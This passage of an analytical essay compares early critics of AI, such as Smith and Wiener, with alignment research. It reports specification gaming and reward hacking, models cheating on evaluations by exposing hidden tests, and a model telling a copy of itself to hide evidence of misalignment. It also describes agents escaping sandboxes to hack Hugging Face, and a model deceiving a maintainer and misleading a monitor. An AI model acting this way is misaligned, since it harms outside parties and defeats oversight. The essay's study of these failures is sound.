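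Roytburg and Miller acknowledge several limits. The labels depend on their choice of terms, and the network leaves out the 78 per cent of authors who have only one paper. They did not include journals, preprints or online forums, though much writing on AI risk appears on forums. People can also learn from each other without writing together, so an engineer who had read all of Suchman's books but never published with an anthropologist would look isolated in this network.

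### What the papers discuss

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, analysed the texts of 3,555 papers from the two fields and found that the fields share several problems. Researchers in both worry that nobody can explain what AI models do. Ethics researchers may want explanations so that a rejected loan applicant has a reason she can act on, while safety researchers may want them in order to monitor and control a model's behaviour. Researchers in both fields also distrust popular benchmarks and study how a system might learn people's values. Other subjects appear almost entirely in one field. Only the ethics papers discuss design methods in which the people affected take part, while agents that improve themselves and outsiders who tamper with an agent's reward signal appear mostly in safety papers.

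Researchers in the two fields rarely discussed each other's work, even when they shared a problem. A language model scored each paper on how far it engaged with the other field's positions and how far it combined the two fields' concerns. By these scores, 95.4 per cent of the papers did little of either. Three quarters of the ethics papers and 60 per cent of the safety papers never referred to the other field. Open hostility was also rare, with only 1.48 per cent of ethics papers and 0.34 per cent of safety papers rejecting the other field's approach without trying to combine the two. The quarrel over the pause letter was therefore not typical of the research.

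A paper isn't necessarily at fault for leaving out the other field's concerns. Someone who writes about detecting faulty sensor readings has little reason to discuss face recognition, and in any two specialised fields, most papers would probably not mention the other field's work. The scores are also rough. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh rated 272 papers themselves, their ratings matched the model's only moderately at first. Agreement improved after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own ratings, so the later agreement is a weaker check on the scores.

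Of the 59 papers that did both, about three in ten deal with moral reasoning, compared with one in ten of the papers that did neither. They typically apply a safety technique to the question of whose values a system should follow. None of the 59 deals with robustness, the ability of a system to withstand attacks and unusual conditions. Suchman had raised a version of the question about values in her dispute with Winograd, so at least one of the critics' subjects now interests some people in both fields.

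### A separation older than the data

Bristow and colleagues reject the division into two fields that both studies assume. In the stereotypes they describe, one camp worries about bias and blames society, while the other worries about extinction and looks for technical solutions. They list questions that divide people differently, such as whether AI will soon do most paid work, whether companies should release their models openly, and whether anyone can slow the race between companies. A person can expect very powerful AI soon and fear mainly what its owners will do with it. Bristow and colleagues worry that people who keep hearing about two camps will feel obliged to join one. Roytburg and Miller's finding of many mixed authors supports their view, even if the term-matching exaggerates the number by treating words as common as "testing" and "validation" as safety terms.

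The two fields also don't correspond to the two sides of the 1980s and 1990s. Roytburg and Miller include both "machine ethics" and "value-sensitive design" in their ethics terms, which groups a subject the critics mostly ignored with the critics' successors. Most of the people in their network are computer scientists. An anthropologist who publishes books and STS journal articles would not appear in it, and neither would someone who writes about AI risk only on LessWrong.

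The studies show that working on similar problems is not enough to make researchers cite or work with each other, which is evidence that a difference in subject does not fully explain the distance today. But Roytburg and Miller's data begin in 2020, long after the separation, and neither study can show whether institutions, funders or doubts about AI's abilities caused it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not analyze funding, though they think it may be one of the main causes of open hostility. They also suggest that an anthropologist might study how each field's mix of disciplines affects its disputes.

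For evidence about earlier decades, someone could compare how often writers on AI risk since 2000 have cited Suchman, Collins and Forsythe with how often they have cited economists and philosophers. Economists work in other departments too, yet Omohundro borrowed one of their theorems. If such borrowing is common but citations of Suchman, Collins and Forsythe are rare, separate departments and conferences can't be the whole explanation.

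## Which alignment problems the critics had described, and which they had not

In his 1985 talk to physicians, "The Limits of Correctness", Brian Cantwell Smith came closer than any other critic to describing an alignment problem. The talk was about program verification, in which computer scientists try to prove mathematically that programs are correct. The Pentagon had spent many millions of dollars on it, and General Electric hoped it would keep bugs out of washing machines. Smith thought that people could not sleep more easily even if someone proved that the software controlling nuclear weapons was correct.

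### Program, specification, model and world

The argument rests on the program, the specification, the model and the world. The program is the list of instructions that the computer follows. The specification describes the result without giving the steps. For a milk round, the specification might be one delivery to each shop by the shortest route, while the program would send the van four blocks north, then right, then to the grocer on the corner. People write both in terms of a model, a picture of the situation that keeps some details and drops the rest. A model for a drug-dosing program would probably include the patient's weight but not his taste in music. The model simplifies the world, where the patient receives the actual drug.

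A proof of correctness shows that any system obeying the program will satisfy the specification. Since people write both the program and the specification in terms of the same model, the proof cannot show that the model is wrong. Smith thought it "somewhere between misleading and immoral" to call this correctness, and suggested "relative consistency" instead. He said that systems very often failed because of how their models related to the world, and that nobody had a theory of that relationship.

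His main example was the false alarm of 5 October 1960, when the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland picked up the rising moon, something its designers had not predicted. A proof would have shown that the program handled radar signals as specified, but the specification would presumably have left out the moon too. The people who met to assess the threat noticed that the system was new, that international tension was not especially high, and that Khrushchev was in New York.

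Those people caught the error, but they also make such a system hard to verify, because nobody can prove much about how operators will behave. Designers who want a proof are therefore tempted to leave people out, but then nobody is there to catch the next error like the moonrise. *Limiting Program Verification* (Ladkin 1996), a computer scientist's reply to Smith, proposed a conditional specification, which states what the system will do if the operator follows his instructions. Such a specification is rigorous, but it doesn't cover what happens if the operator panics and departs from them.

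### A proven program that gives the wrong answer

Smith then imagined a program for splitting a number *C* into two factors. The specification requires numbers *A* and *B* such that *A* × *B* = *C*. The program tries one pair after another until it finds one that works, and someone proves that it meets the specification. The programmer gives it 14, expecting 2 and 7, but it returns 1 and 14, and it will return 1 and the original number every time. The proof is correct, but the programmer forgot to exclude 1 in the specification.

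The obvious repair, requiring that neither *A* nor *B* equal 1, would still let the program return −1 and −14, as Smith pointed out. He also wrote "numbers" rather than "whole numbers" in his specification, so 28 and 0.5 would satisfy it too. If the programmer requires whole numbers greater than 1, then 13 has no answer, and someone must decide what the program should do with primes.

Outside arithmetic, there is no end to the conditions a specification can leave out. Smith asked his audience to imagine ordering refrigerators under a contract so precise that they would be happy with anything that met it. It might require a temperature between 3 and 6 degrees, no more than 200 watts, a manufacturing cost under $100 and half a cubic metre of space. A cold plastic bag might meet these terms, and so might a refrigerator that flings projectiles across the kitchen when someone opens the door. The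 contract is also too strict, because a customer who runs a toaster inside a good refrigerator could complain that it no longer meets the temperature requirement. Ordinary contracts work because the people who read them share common sense, which the programs of 1985 did not have.

Smith also asked, "If being correct means doing what was intended, whose intent matters?" In his example, the people want peace. The president takes this to mean a strong defence, and the Defense Department takes that to mean nuclear weapons. The weapons designers want radar monitoring, the computer companies have to recognise six radar patterns, and the engineers build amplifiers. Finally, a technician writes a program that responds to the difference between two volts and four volts on one wire.

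He left the question open, listing it among issues he did not have time to discuss. The usual definition of alignment also leaves it open, because it refers to the intentions of a system's makers or users, and the technician is one of the makers.

Smith expected someone to propose building responsibility and morality into the computer. He was skeptical of the idea because nobody could say what responsibility consists of. A soldier has to obey orders, yet he can face a court martial for obeying an order to murder civilians. No list of instructions specifies exactly when he must disobey, so armies rely on his judgement. Developers can now partly get around this problem by training a model on examples of good and bad answers, which weakens Smith's objection to trying. But without a description of responsibility, they have no exact standard for checking what the model has learned.

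### From a gap to a search for gaps

Researchers today would recognise the answers 1 and 14 as typical of specification gaming, which they call reward hacking when the objective is a reward given during training. The gap in the specification is the same in both cases, but a trained system comes to exploit it in a different way.

Given 14, Smith's program returns 1 and 14 only because it starts its search at 1. If it started at 2, it would return 2 and 7, and nobody might notice the gap in the specification until someone entered a prime. Given 13, it would return 13 and 1. Suppose a developer trains a program and awards one point for every answer that meets the specification. Searching for the real factors of a large number is slow, and might succeed within the time limit in, say, 30 per cent of cases. Answering "1 and the number itself" succeeds every time. Training strengthens whatever earns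 more points, so the program will tend towards this answer even if it began by searching for the real factors. A trained program is therefore likely to end up in a gap that a hand-written program might rarely reach.

This has happened in program verification itself. Some researchers now train language models to write code in Dafny, a programming language with a verifier that checks code against a formal specification, and reward the model when the code passes. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that one model learned to write code that returned a constant or did nothing where a weak specification permitted it. The verifier made no error in judging this code "correct relative to the specification", which is almost exactly Smith's phrase. The model also earned partial credit for code that compiled but did not pass verification,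 and it drifted towards templates that reliably compiled.

The model can also create the gap itself. Smith had noticed that people who try to prove a program correct usually end up adjusting both the program and the specification until the two agree. In *Re:Form* (2025), a model rewarded for writing specifications consistent with a given program learned to write ones so weak that they were trivially true. *SpecRL* (2026) gives two examples of empty conditions. "Ensures true" is satisfied by any result, and "requires false" restricts the specification to cases that can never arise. The researchers gave no reward for either, since a model might otherwise learn to prefer them to an honest attempt that fails. Similar conditions appear in the problem sets researchers use for testing. For *ExVerus* (2026), researchers had a language model judge each problem in one set five times, kept those that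 passed a majority vote, and were left with 67. The general danger, according to *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), is that if the model also writes the specification, a verified program "certifies whatever the model chose to state".

A larger case came in June 2026, when METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, a new OpenAI model, and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. METR counts a model as cheating if it raises its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that would reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR had given the model more than 100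 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a whole day. The time horizon METR calculated from these tasks depended almost entirely on how it treated the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's usual method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
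| Counted as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

METR does not regard any of these as a robust measurement. It adds that the prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate does not depend only on the model. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions. OpenAI acknowledges some cheating in its own documentation for the model, as Buntz (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* on the day of the release.

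Smith's analysis explains part of this. The hidden tests were a proxy for solving the problem, and a program could pass them without solving it. But Smith's factoring program could not search for the answer sheet. He could also take his time correcting its specification, because the program would not search for a way around the new condition.

### Wiener and other predecessors

The flyingpenguin blog post *LLM Falling Down, Falling Down* says METR's post presented a sixty-year-old failure as new. That would date the failure to before Smith, to the time of Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines.

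In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the idea that nothing comes out of a machine except what people have put into it. Checkers programs already adjusted their strategy by studying past games, and after 10 to 20 hours they could beat the people who had programmed them. He expected armies to use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Since nobody could train such a machine on real nuclear wars, it would have to learn from a war game. If the game's rules for winning differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice the nation's survival. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner by making bottles nobody would buy.

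In a May 1960 article in *Science*, Wiener compared automated machines to the magic in fairy tales, which grants a wish exactly as spoken. He wrote that people who cannot interfere with a machine once it has started had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". The article appeared five months before the early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, mistook the rising moon for a missile attack.

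Wiener described two problems that Smith did not. A machine that learns can find strategies that its programmers did not foresee, and it may work too fast for people to understand what it is doing until it is too late to turn it off. Wiener also saw a contradiction in wanting a slave who is both intelligent and obedient, and thought that more capable machines would bring the dominance of machines nearer. Smith explains more clearly what goes wrong with a specification, but Wiener's account is closer to what METR found.

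Other computer scientists had attacked program verification before Smith. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process in which they explain the proof to colleagues, referees check it, and other people use the result and find new proofs of it. They wrote that nobody does this with the long, unreadable proof of a program, and that anyone who tried to share one with colleagues would soon be "a social pariah". They also thought that many real programs had specifications too complex for the method. Their paper reads more like sociology of science than any other attack on verification.

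Ladkin even denied that Smith had told software engineers anything new. Almost everyone in the field, he wrote, already accepted that a proof does not guarantee that a program will do what people intend. He also thought Smith had overreached, because a description can omit details without distorting anything. "My jacket is red" is true whether or not the speaker mentions the buttons. And some programs only do mathematics, so their specifications can be exactly right. That is a fair correction, but the factoring program also does only mathematics, and its first specification was still wrong. Ladkin grants that mistakes in mathematical requirements can be hard to find.

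Someone who already knows about reward hacking can find it in almost any old warning about literal-minded machines, including the story of the monkey's paw, so it is easy to give Smith too much credit. A fairer test is whether a text explains how the failure comes about. Smith's talk meets this test because he identifies the missing condition and shows why the proof cannot reveal it. The same talk also makes a claim about telephone conversations that language models have since made out of date. It is doubtful how much of Smith's success belongs to science studies. He did say that computers sit in complex social settings, and described an operator who mounted a training tape of a Soviet attack on a machine that then went into live service, but he set this matter aside too. The argument that holds up best in 2026 came from a computer scientist and philosopher, and many of his opponents in computing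 already accepted its conclusion.

### Hoare's objection

Warnings about software had a poor record by the mid-1990s. Hoare (1996) asked why in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* He was an Oxford computer scientist who had done much to develop program proofs, so he had no motive to understate the danger. In the 1970s, people could reasonably expect errors to limit the size of programs. Twenty years later, telephone exchanges ran continuously on tens of millions of lines of code, updated thousands of times a year, and almost none of it had been proved correct. Hoare cited Donald Mackenzie's analysis of several thousand deaths reliably attributed to dependence on computers. Software errors explained only about ten of them, most from wrong radiation doses in cancer treatment.

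He credited careful reviews, severe testing, generous safety margins and years of repairs. He also thought that people use even general-purpose programs very repetitively, so they soon run into the errors that matter and seldom meet the rest. A typical remaining error might not recur for 5,000 years. If users still find a hundred new errors of this kind each year, the system must contain about half a million.

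This is strong evidence against general pessimism about software, but weaker evidence against Smith's argument. He too had said that people come to trust programs through long use in their intended setting, with room for failure, and missile defence could not have had such use. Hoare, in turn, called the step from requirements to specification the most crucial in a project. Nancy Leveson, the software safety expert whom Weld and Etzioni had cited, later went further, writing in a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". Mackenzie's ten deaths might not include those caused by a program that faithfully carried out an unsafe requirement.

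Hoare's half a million errors are a bigger difficulty for anyone who wants to extend his optimism to trained systems. They are harmless because nobody is looking for them, but a system that earns a higher score by finding one has an incentive to search outside the commonly used parts of a program. Hoare also recommended choosing tests at random at the last minute, because programmers under pressure might adapt a program to pass known tests and neglect the rest of the specification. Keeping tests secret serves the same purpose, but GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reveal the secret tests.

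### Tests, simulations and values

Smith and Parnas both objected that nobody could test missile defence before the war it was for. A revision of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a similar caution that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. The reasons differ, because OpenAI can test Astra every day. But after release people will use it in situations that nobody thought to test, and the model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. The critics described the problem of having to trust a system before seeing it in its real setting, but they did not foresee that a system might behave differently during tests.

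Smith's point about simulation has lasted better. Engineers build a simulation from the same model as the program, so it will include a moonrise only if they have thought of the moon. A test environment for AI likewise contains the problems its builders expected. At Thule, the designers had not accounted for the moonrise, and it misled the program. In METR's tests, however, the environment itself contained a route to the hidden source code that its builders had apparently overlooked, and the model used it.

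The critics had the most to contribute on the question of whose values a system contains. Suchman asked who chose the categories in The Coordinator and whose interests they served, and Alison Adam asked whose common sense the programmers were typing into Cyc. Both questions apply unchanged to a language model that learns from human ratings, because somebody recruits the raters, writes their instructions and settles their disagreements. In Smith's chain from peace to voltage, intentions can also change at every step, even if each person does an honest job.

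But in each of these cases the machine ends up with somebody's values. A company's managers, its clerks and their union might all agree on what makes a good reply to a customer, and rate thousands of replies accordingly. A model trained on these ratings may still learn to write replies that merely sound confident, if confident replies tend to get higher ratings. Finding out who chose the values would not reveal this, because nobody decided that replies should sound confident.

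### What the critics did not describe

Four problems that alignment researchers now study seem to be missing from the critics' work of the 1980s and 1990s. The machines of the time only partly explain the omission, since Wiener had written about learning programs a generation earlier.

One problem the critics had not described is the instrumental goal, which a system pursues because it helps with almost any other goal. Omohundro's chess robot disables its off switch because staying on helps it play chess. Smith and Parnas feared that missile software might start a war by mistake, but neither suggested that it would resist being shut down. Wiener came closer when he compared an intelligent machine to a clever slave, although he did not work out why such a machine would seek control if its purpose were ordinary.

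The critics also wrote perceptively about how machines mislead people, but they attributed this mostly to people. Users of ELIZA read meaning into its replies, and salesmen exaggerated what expert systems could do. METR describes attempts at deception by the model itself. The incidents that OpenAI shared with METR included some in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR found it reassuring that such behaviour was obvious enough for OpenAI to catch. It would worry more if a later model misbehaved much less, because that model might only have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks that outsiders cannot tell whether such a model has improved or is hiding its misbehaviour without deep access to the company's internal systems.

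A closely related problem is behaviour that changes under evaluation. OpenAI uses the term "verbalized metagaming" for cases in which a model, in the reasoning it writes out before answering, considers how someone will grade or reward it. This might have been a natural subject for an anthropologist, since fieldworkers know that people may act differently when observed. But the photocopier that Suchman filmed could detect little more than buttons and paper, so it would have behaved the same without the camera.

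The last is a goal that a system learns in training and that differs from the one its developers rewarded. Suppose they reward a robot only when it gets out of a building, and every training building has a green sign over the exit. The robot may learn to head for green signs, which works until it enters a building with a green sign over the storeroom. The developers' specification was right, unlike the one for Smith's factoring program, but the robot still goes to the storeroom. The kind of proof that Smith warned people not to overrate would be valuable here. If the developers' model of buildings allowed for green signs in other places, an attempt to prove that the robot always gets out would fail, and they would discover the problem before anyone relied on the robot in a fire.

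## Whether the alignment community lost anything by ignoring the critics

Reading the critics would not have taught alignment researchers about learned goals, or about models that behave differently when tested, because the critics had described neither. The researchers may still have missed something else. That was a loss if it meant they found a problem late or reinvented a published method, or if a system did harm that the older work would have helped to prevent. The loss came from ignoring critics such as Suchman only if the missing idea was particular to them and could not be found in any engineering textbook.

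A delay in taking up an idea matters only once the idea would have been useful. *Plans and Situated Actions* came out in 1987, but nobody in 2001 could have used it to study how an office adapts to a Friendly AI, because no such machine existed. People who wrote about AI risk then had only arguments to work on. It is fairer to measure the delay from about 2016, when the phrase "AI alignment" was new and researchers had learning systems to experiment with.

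### Methods that came late

In 2023 Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a "sociotechnical" way to evaluate AI models, in three layers. Suppose a company offers a chatbot for medical questions. The first layer is what the model can do by itself, such as answering 950 of 1,000 test questions correctly. The second is what happens when people use it. Even with that score, a man who describes his chest pain as indigestion may get a correct answer about indigestion and stay at home. The third is the wider effect, such as a clinic closing its telephone line because most callers have switched to the chatbot. Weidinger and her colleagues found that existing evaluations mostly covered only the first layer. Suchman's photocopier study was a second-layer evaluation, since users went wrong even though the adviser followed its plan.

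Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology started from system safety, a branch of engineering that grew up around missiles and aircraft. In the approach of Nancy Leveson, its best-known theorist, an analyst first lists the losses that nobody will accept. The analyst then diagrams who controls what and what each controller can see, and asks how each might give a harmful instruction or fail to give a necessary one. Either can cause an accident even if every component works as designed. Dobbe published a chapter applying system safety to AI in 2022. In 2025 he responded to the International AI Safety Report, a government-backed survey of research on AI's dangers, and complained that the report treated safety mainly as a technical property of models.

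In "AI safety on whose terms?" (*Science*, 2023), the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson argued that technologists should not decide by themselves which harms count or whose values a safe system should follow. This is a demand rather than a method, and it closely resembles what Suchman had asked about The Coordinator thirty years earlier.

Counting from 2016, these ideas reached AI safety six or seven years late. The critics can claim credit for Lazar and Nelson's point and much of Weidinger's. They have a weaker claim to Dobbe's, because Leveson was an engineer whose work a safety researcher could have found without reading science studies, as Weld and Etzioni did in 1994.

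### What alignment researchers worked out for themselves

Some of the same ideas had appeared earlier in alignment research. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, examine 29 directions of technical research for their possible effect on human survival. They sort these directions by how many people and how many AI systems are involved, and question whether it is enough to study one person instructing one machine. When several people share a machine, someone has to decide whose instructions count, as in the offices that bought The Coordinator.

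Critch and Krueger also list "hazardous social conditions" that could lead to catastrophe. These include unsafe races between developers and "human enfeeblement", which is close to what Collins calls the Surrender. They think today's problems of fairness and accountability could eventually become matters of survival if AI grows powerful enough, just as badly governed institutions can endanger the public now. They discuss possible bad side effects of every research direction, a habit they think computer science lacked. They quote computer scientists who compare their field to a medical profession that writes only about the benefits of its treatments.

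So alignment researchers could recognise power and conflicting interests as part of the problem. But the research directions are technical. They include ways for several parties to share control of a running program, and Suchman would have asked who gets to be included.

Alignment researchers also recognized, without the critics' help, that what people say they want can differ from what they want. Andrus and colleagues describe how AI safety moved from specified rewards to intended ones, because people struggle to spell out the context that makes sense of their goals. Collins and Suchman had been saying something similar about rules for years. The alignment researchers' remedy, which drew on economics and game theory, was to have a program infer people's preferences from their behavior. Dean and colleagues find this elegant because designers do not have to settle the contentious question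 of which values are at stake.

A program that infers what people care about from their behavior can also go wrong in a way that a fieldworker would expect. Suppose it watches a night-shift nurse who checks the two rooms beside her desk every half hour and the far rooms every two hours. The program may infer that she cares more about the nearby patients, when she is actually alone on the ward and has to stay within earshot of the telephone. A designer could add the telephone to the program's model but would first have to learn about it, and an hour's conversation with the nurse would probably be enough. Here the critics' fieldwork methods would have helped more than their conclusions.

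A few people, such as Agre's former collaborator David Chapman, could have brought those methods to the alignment community. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who wrote with Andrus and Dean about the abstraction traps, was at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, an alignment group where Critch also worked. So by 2021 both literatures were represented in at least one research centre. It is uncertain how often people on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, a related site for technical work, read Agre, Suchman or Smith, since forum writers need not cite what they have read.

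Wider reading would have had a drawback. The critics had no theory of what a highly capable agent would do, and their predictions about what machines could not do have a poor record. A student who believed those predictions in 2005 would have had little reason to study how a machine might resist being switched off. Only a handful of people were working on that question, so losing even two or three of them to doubt might have done more harm than a late start on sociotechnical evaluation. Researchers could have read selectively, since one can accept Smith's argument about specifications without believing that machines will stay weak. But in 2005 it was not obvious which of the critics' claims would last.

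Some of the aims also conflict. Jha and colleagues distinguish harms caused by an incompetent system from harms caused by a system that is competent at the wrong thing. If developers train a model to stop inventing facts, it will spread less misinformation, which is what many critics of today's AI want. The same training might make a system with bad aims more effective, so someone who fears a takeover may want other precautions in place first. Researchers therefore can't simply combine the two programmes, though that isn't a reason to prefer inaccurate models.

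### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Some incidents in 2026 are a harder test, because models misbehaved and the companies in charge of them failed to stop it.

In July OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into software. Each agent, a model working through a task by itself, ran on an isolated virtual computer and was not supposed to reach the internet or talk to other agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents did both, and then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, summarises an inquiry he carried out for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, with two METR staff members. They found that between 7 and 13 July about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board to help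 each other cheat, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents wrote out their reasoning as they worked, and the reason they gave most often for joining the attack was to learn how the test's scorer worked so they could trick it. Most of them already had the right answer by cheating. But some agents had read a paper about the test, and word spread on the board that the scorer would also check how an agent had obtained its answer. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this. The agents kept up the attack for days and gained no points from it.

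OpenAI's training had probably made this more likely. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that during one training run agents increasingly probed and exploited their surroundings when their proper tools failed, and sometimes earned a reward for it. Alignment research explains this part well, since the cheating was reward hacking. Some agents also abandoned their own tasks and collected passwords and access for the group, much as Omohundro had predicted. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (thezvi, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls the agents' behaviour "exactly what has been predicted", on more levels at once than he had thought possible.

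The events on the message board are less familiar. One agent noted in its reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, and it paused. When another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first treated this as permission and carried on. Winograd and Flores had built The Coordinator on a theory in which words such as "I authorise you" work only if the speaker has the standing to say them, and the second agent had no such standing. Other agents refused to take part, and some argued on the board about whether a plan needed the group's consent. Sociologists who study recorded conversation could use their methods to follow a message from reply to reply and see how it came to count as an order. None of the nine critics had predicted that programs would produce such material.

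The actions of OpenAI's staff need another explanation. In late May, a team there had seen an agent using a message board and forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided the evaluation did not have to stop. In early July the shared service the agents were using broke down. The security team repaired it, which happened to erase the board, and the evaluations resumed. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the repair did not know about the board or understand how much the agents were communicating. OpenAI also had programs that monitor models' written reasoning, but had not applied them to these evaluations. It estimates that the current version of these programs would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

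No theory of goal-directed agents explains why a warning in May did not reach the people who needed it in July. Sociology has a good account of such failures, though it came from outside the critics' work on AI. Diane Vaughan's 1996 study of the space shuttle *Challenger* describes how engineers repeatedly found damaged seals after flights and came to accept the damage because each shuttle had returned safely. Leveson's approach would have led someone to ask in advance what the staff on call could see and who was supposed to tell them about the May warning.

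Suchman's early work on office procedures is relevant to the remedy, in which OpenAI promises clearer rules about when to escalate a concern. A rule cannot settle whether a particular instance of odd traffic is the kind of case it was written for, so somebody still has to judge. One of the new rules allows for doubt in that judgment. When one of the most severe alerts arrives, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

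The independent inquiry did not examine any of this. Greenblatt explains that the agreement with OpenAI limited it to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, and excluded the safeguards and the company's own investigation. The public account of OpenAI's actions therefore comes mostly from OpenAI. Mowshowitz, who worries about losing control of AI, was disappointed that the company's report reflected so little on its decisions and safety culture. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst of them or review the findings. The central questions would be what "motives" lay behind the misbehaviour and how training and deployment produced them, and an inquiry could answer both without interviewing the staff who were on call on 27 June.

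### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

Anthropic's incidents looked at first like a purely organisational failure. An outside partner had built simulated networks for Anthropic's models to attack, and the instructions told the models that they had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, they did have it. While looking for their practice targets, the models broke into three real organisations' systems. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) judged this "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a test). Neither Anthropic nor its partner monitored the evaluations as they ran. A letter from the Office of Representative Casar points out that the earliest incident went unnoticed for roughly three months, and that Anthropic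 began looking only after OpenAI had disclosed its own.

Six weeks later Anthropic changed its mind. For *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), its researchers restarted a model called Claude Mythos 5 from points in the record of its run and gave it clearer evidence that the network was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed the same evidence, piece by piece, to copies of the model that had not been through the run. These copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had been reading the evidence in whatever way let it continue. Anthropic also regretted having said in July what the model believed, when its main source was what the model had written.

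Anthropic still thinks that none of these incidents would have happened if the partner's network had been isolated as intended. That is compatible with its new conclusion, because a reckless model on an isolated network can't harm anyone outside it.

A test by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) helps to separate the two causes. AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), so a misconfigured network cannot explain what happened. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports findings that AISI and Anthropic published in October 2026. The model submitted harmful code to a stranger's software project and invented false identities to press the maintainer into accepting it. In AISI's later trials, it often continued even when told that the target was a real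 person with no connection to the test. Anthropic also replayed the run from one point with different models. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of its replays, while three other models began it in 0 to 13 per cent of theirs.

That comparison changes the model but not the situation. OpenAI did the opposite, giving a model the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT customers receive, and found that the model's tendency to break into infrastructure during the same kind of test could fall more than a hundredfold. Changing either the model or the setup around it would therefore have made a very large difference. Nobody can sensibly divide the blame into percentages, and an investigator who looks at only the model or only the setup will find what seems to be a complete explanation.

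### Did ignoring the critics contribute?

The alignment community probably lost very little in these incidents by ignoring the critics. Sealing off a test network and then checking the seal is ordinary computer security, which people could learn without science studies. By the summer of 2026, Dobbe's chapter and Weidinger's proposal had been in the AI safety literature itself for three or four years. OpenAI had monitors that would have raised the alarm but had not switched them on for these tests. The companies had the knowledge but did not apply it. Outsiders have barely begun to study why, which would mean looking at deadlines, staffing and who had the authority to stop a run. METR's agreement with Anthropic may help, because it allows employees to share confidential information with the investigators.

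The more convincing loss was gradual. For several years after 2016, alignment researchers did little to observe how people work with AI systems or to ask who had chosen the values in them. Andrus and colleagues found in 2021 that researchers in the field mostly considered society only in relation to catastrophe, and seldom examined the field's assumptions or history. Alignment researchers became much better at investigating models than companies. The critics could have taught them some of what they were missing, but so could Leveson or Vaughan.

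### What the critics' successors lost

The scholars who took over the critics' questions missed something as well. Many of them would have found Anthropic's account of July convincing, since it involves a contractor, a misunderstanding and logs that nobody was reading. Anyone who assumed that a program's conduct can always be explained by the people who set it up would have had no reason to restart Mythos 5 and change the evidence. The critics' older habit of asking who benefits from an explanation might have made these scholars suspicious, because a misconfigured network reflects less on a company's product than a reckless model does. They would still have had to run the model again to find out what it would do.

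Their audits are also at risk. To find out whether a hiring program discriminates, an auditor can submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the scores. This works as long as the program treats the auditor's applications like everyone else's. Mythos 5 was more likely to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers. Its written reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's monitoring programs, which accepted that the network was simulated and would have let the incident pass. If a hiring system could distinguish an audit from normal use, matched applications might reveal nothing. Alignment researchers have had to work on this problem, and auditors could borrow their methods of replaying a run and comparing what a model writes with what happens inside it.

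Gebru and her colleagues wrote in 2023 that accountability lies with the builders of AI systems. They were right, but a regulator who holds OpenAI responsible will still want to know what it should change. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, and that 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the board were among those 198. It now plans to reward models for reporting that a task is broken or impossible and for stopping safely. An analysis that treated the agents only as equipment would not have led to that remedy. A sociologist of work might have thought of it, having seen what employees do when managers set a target they cannot reach and give them no acceptable way to say so.
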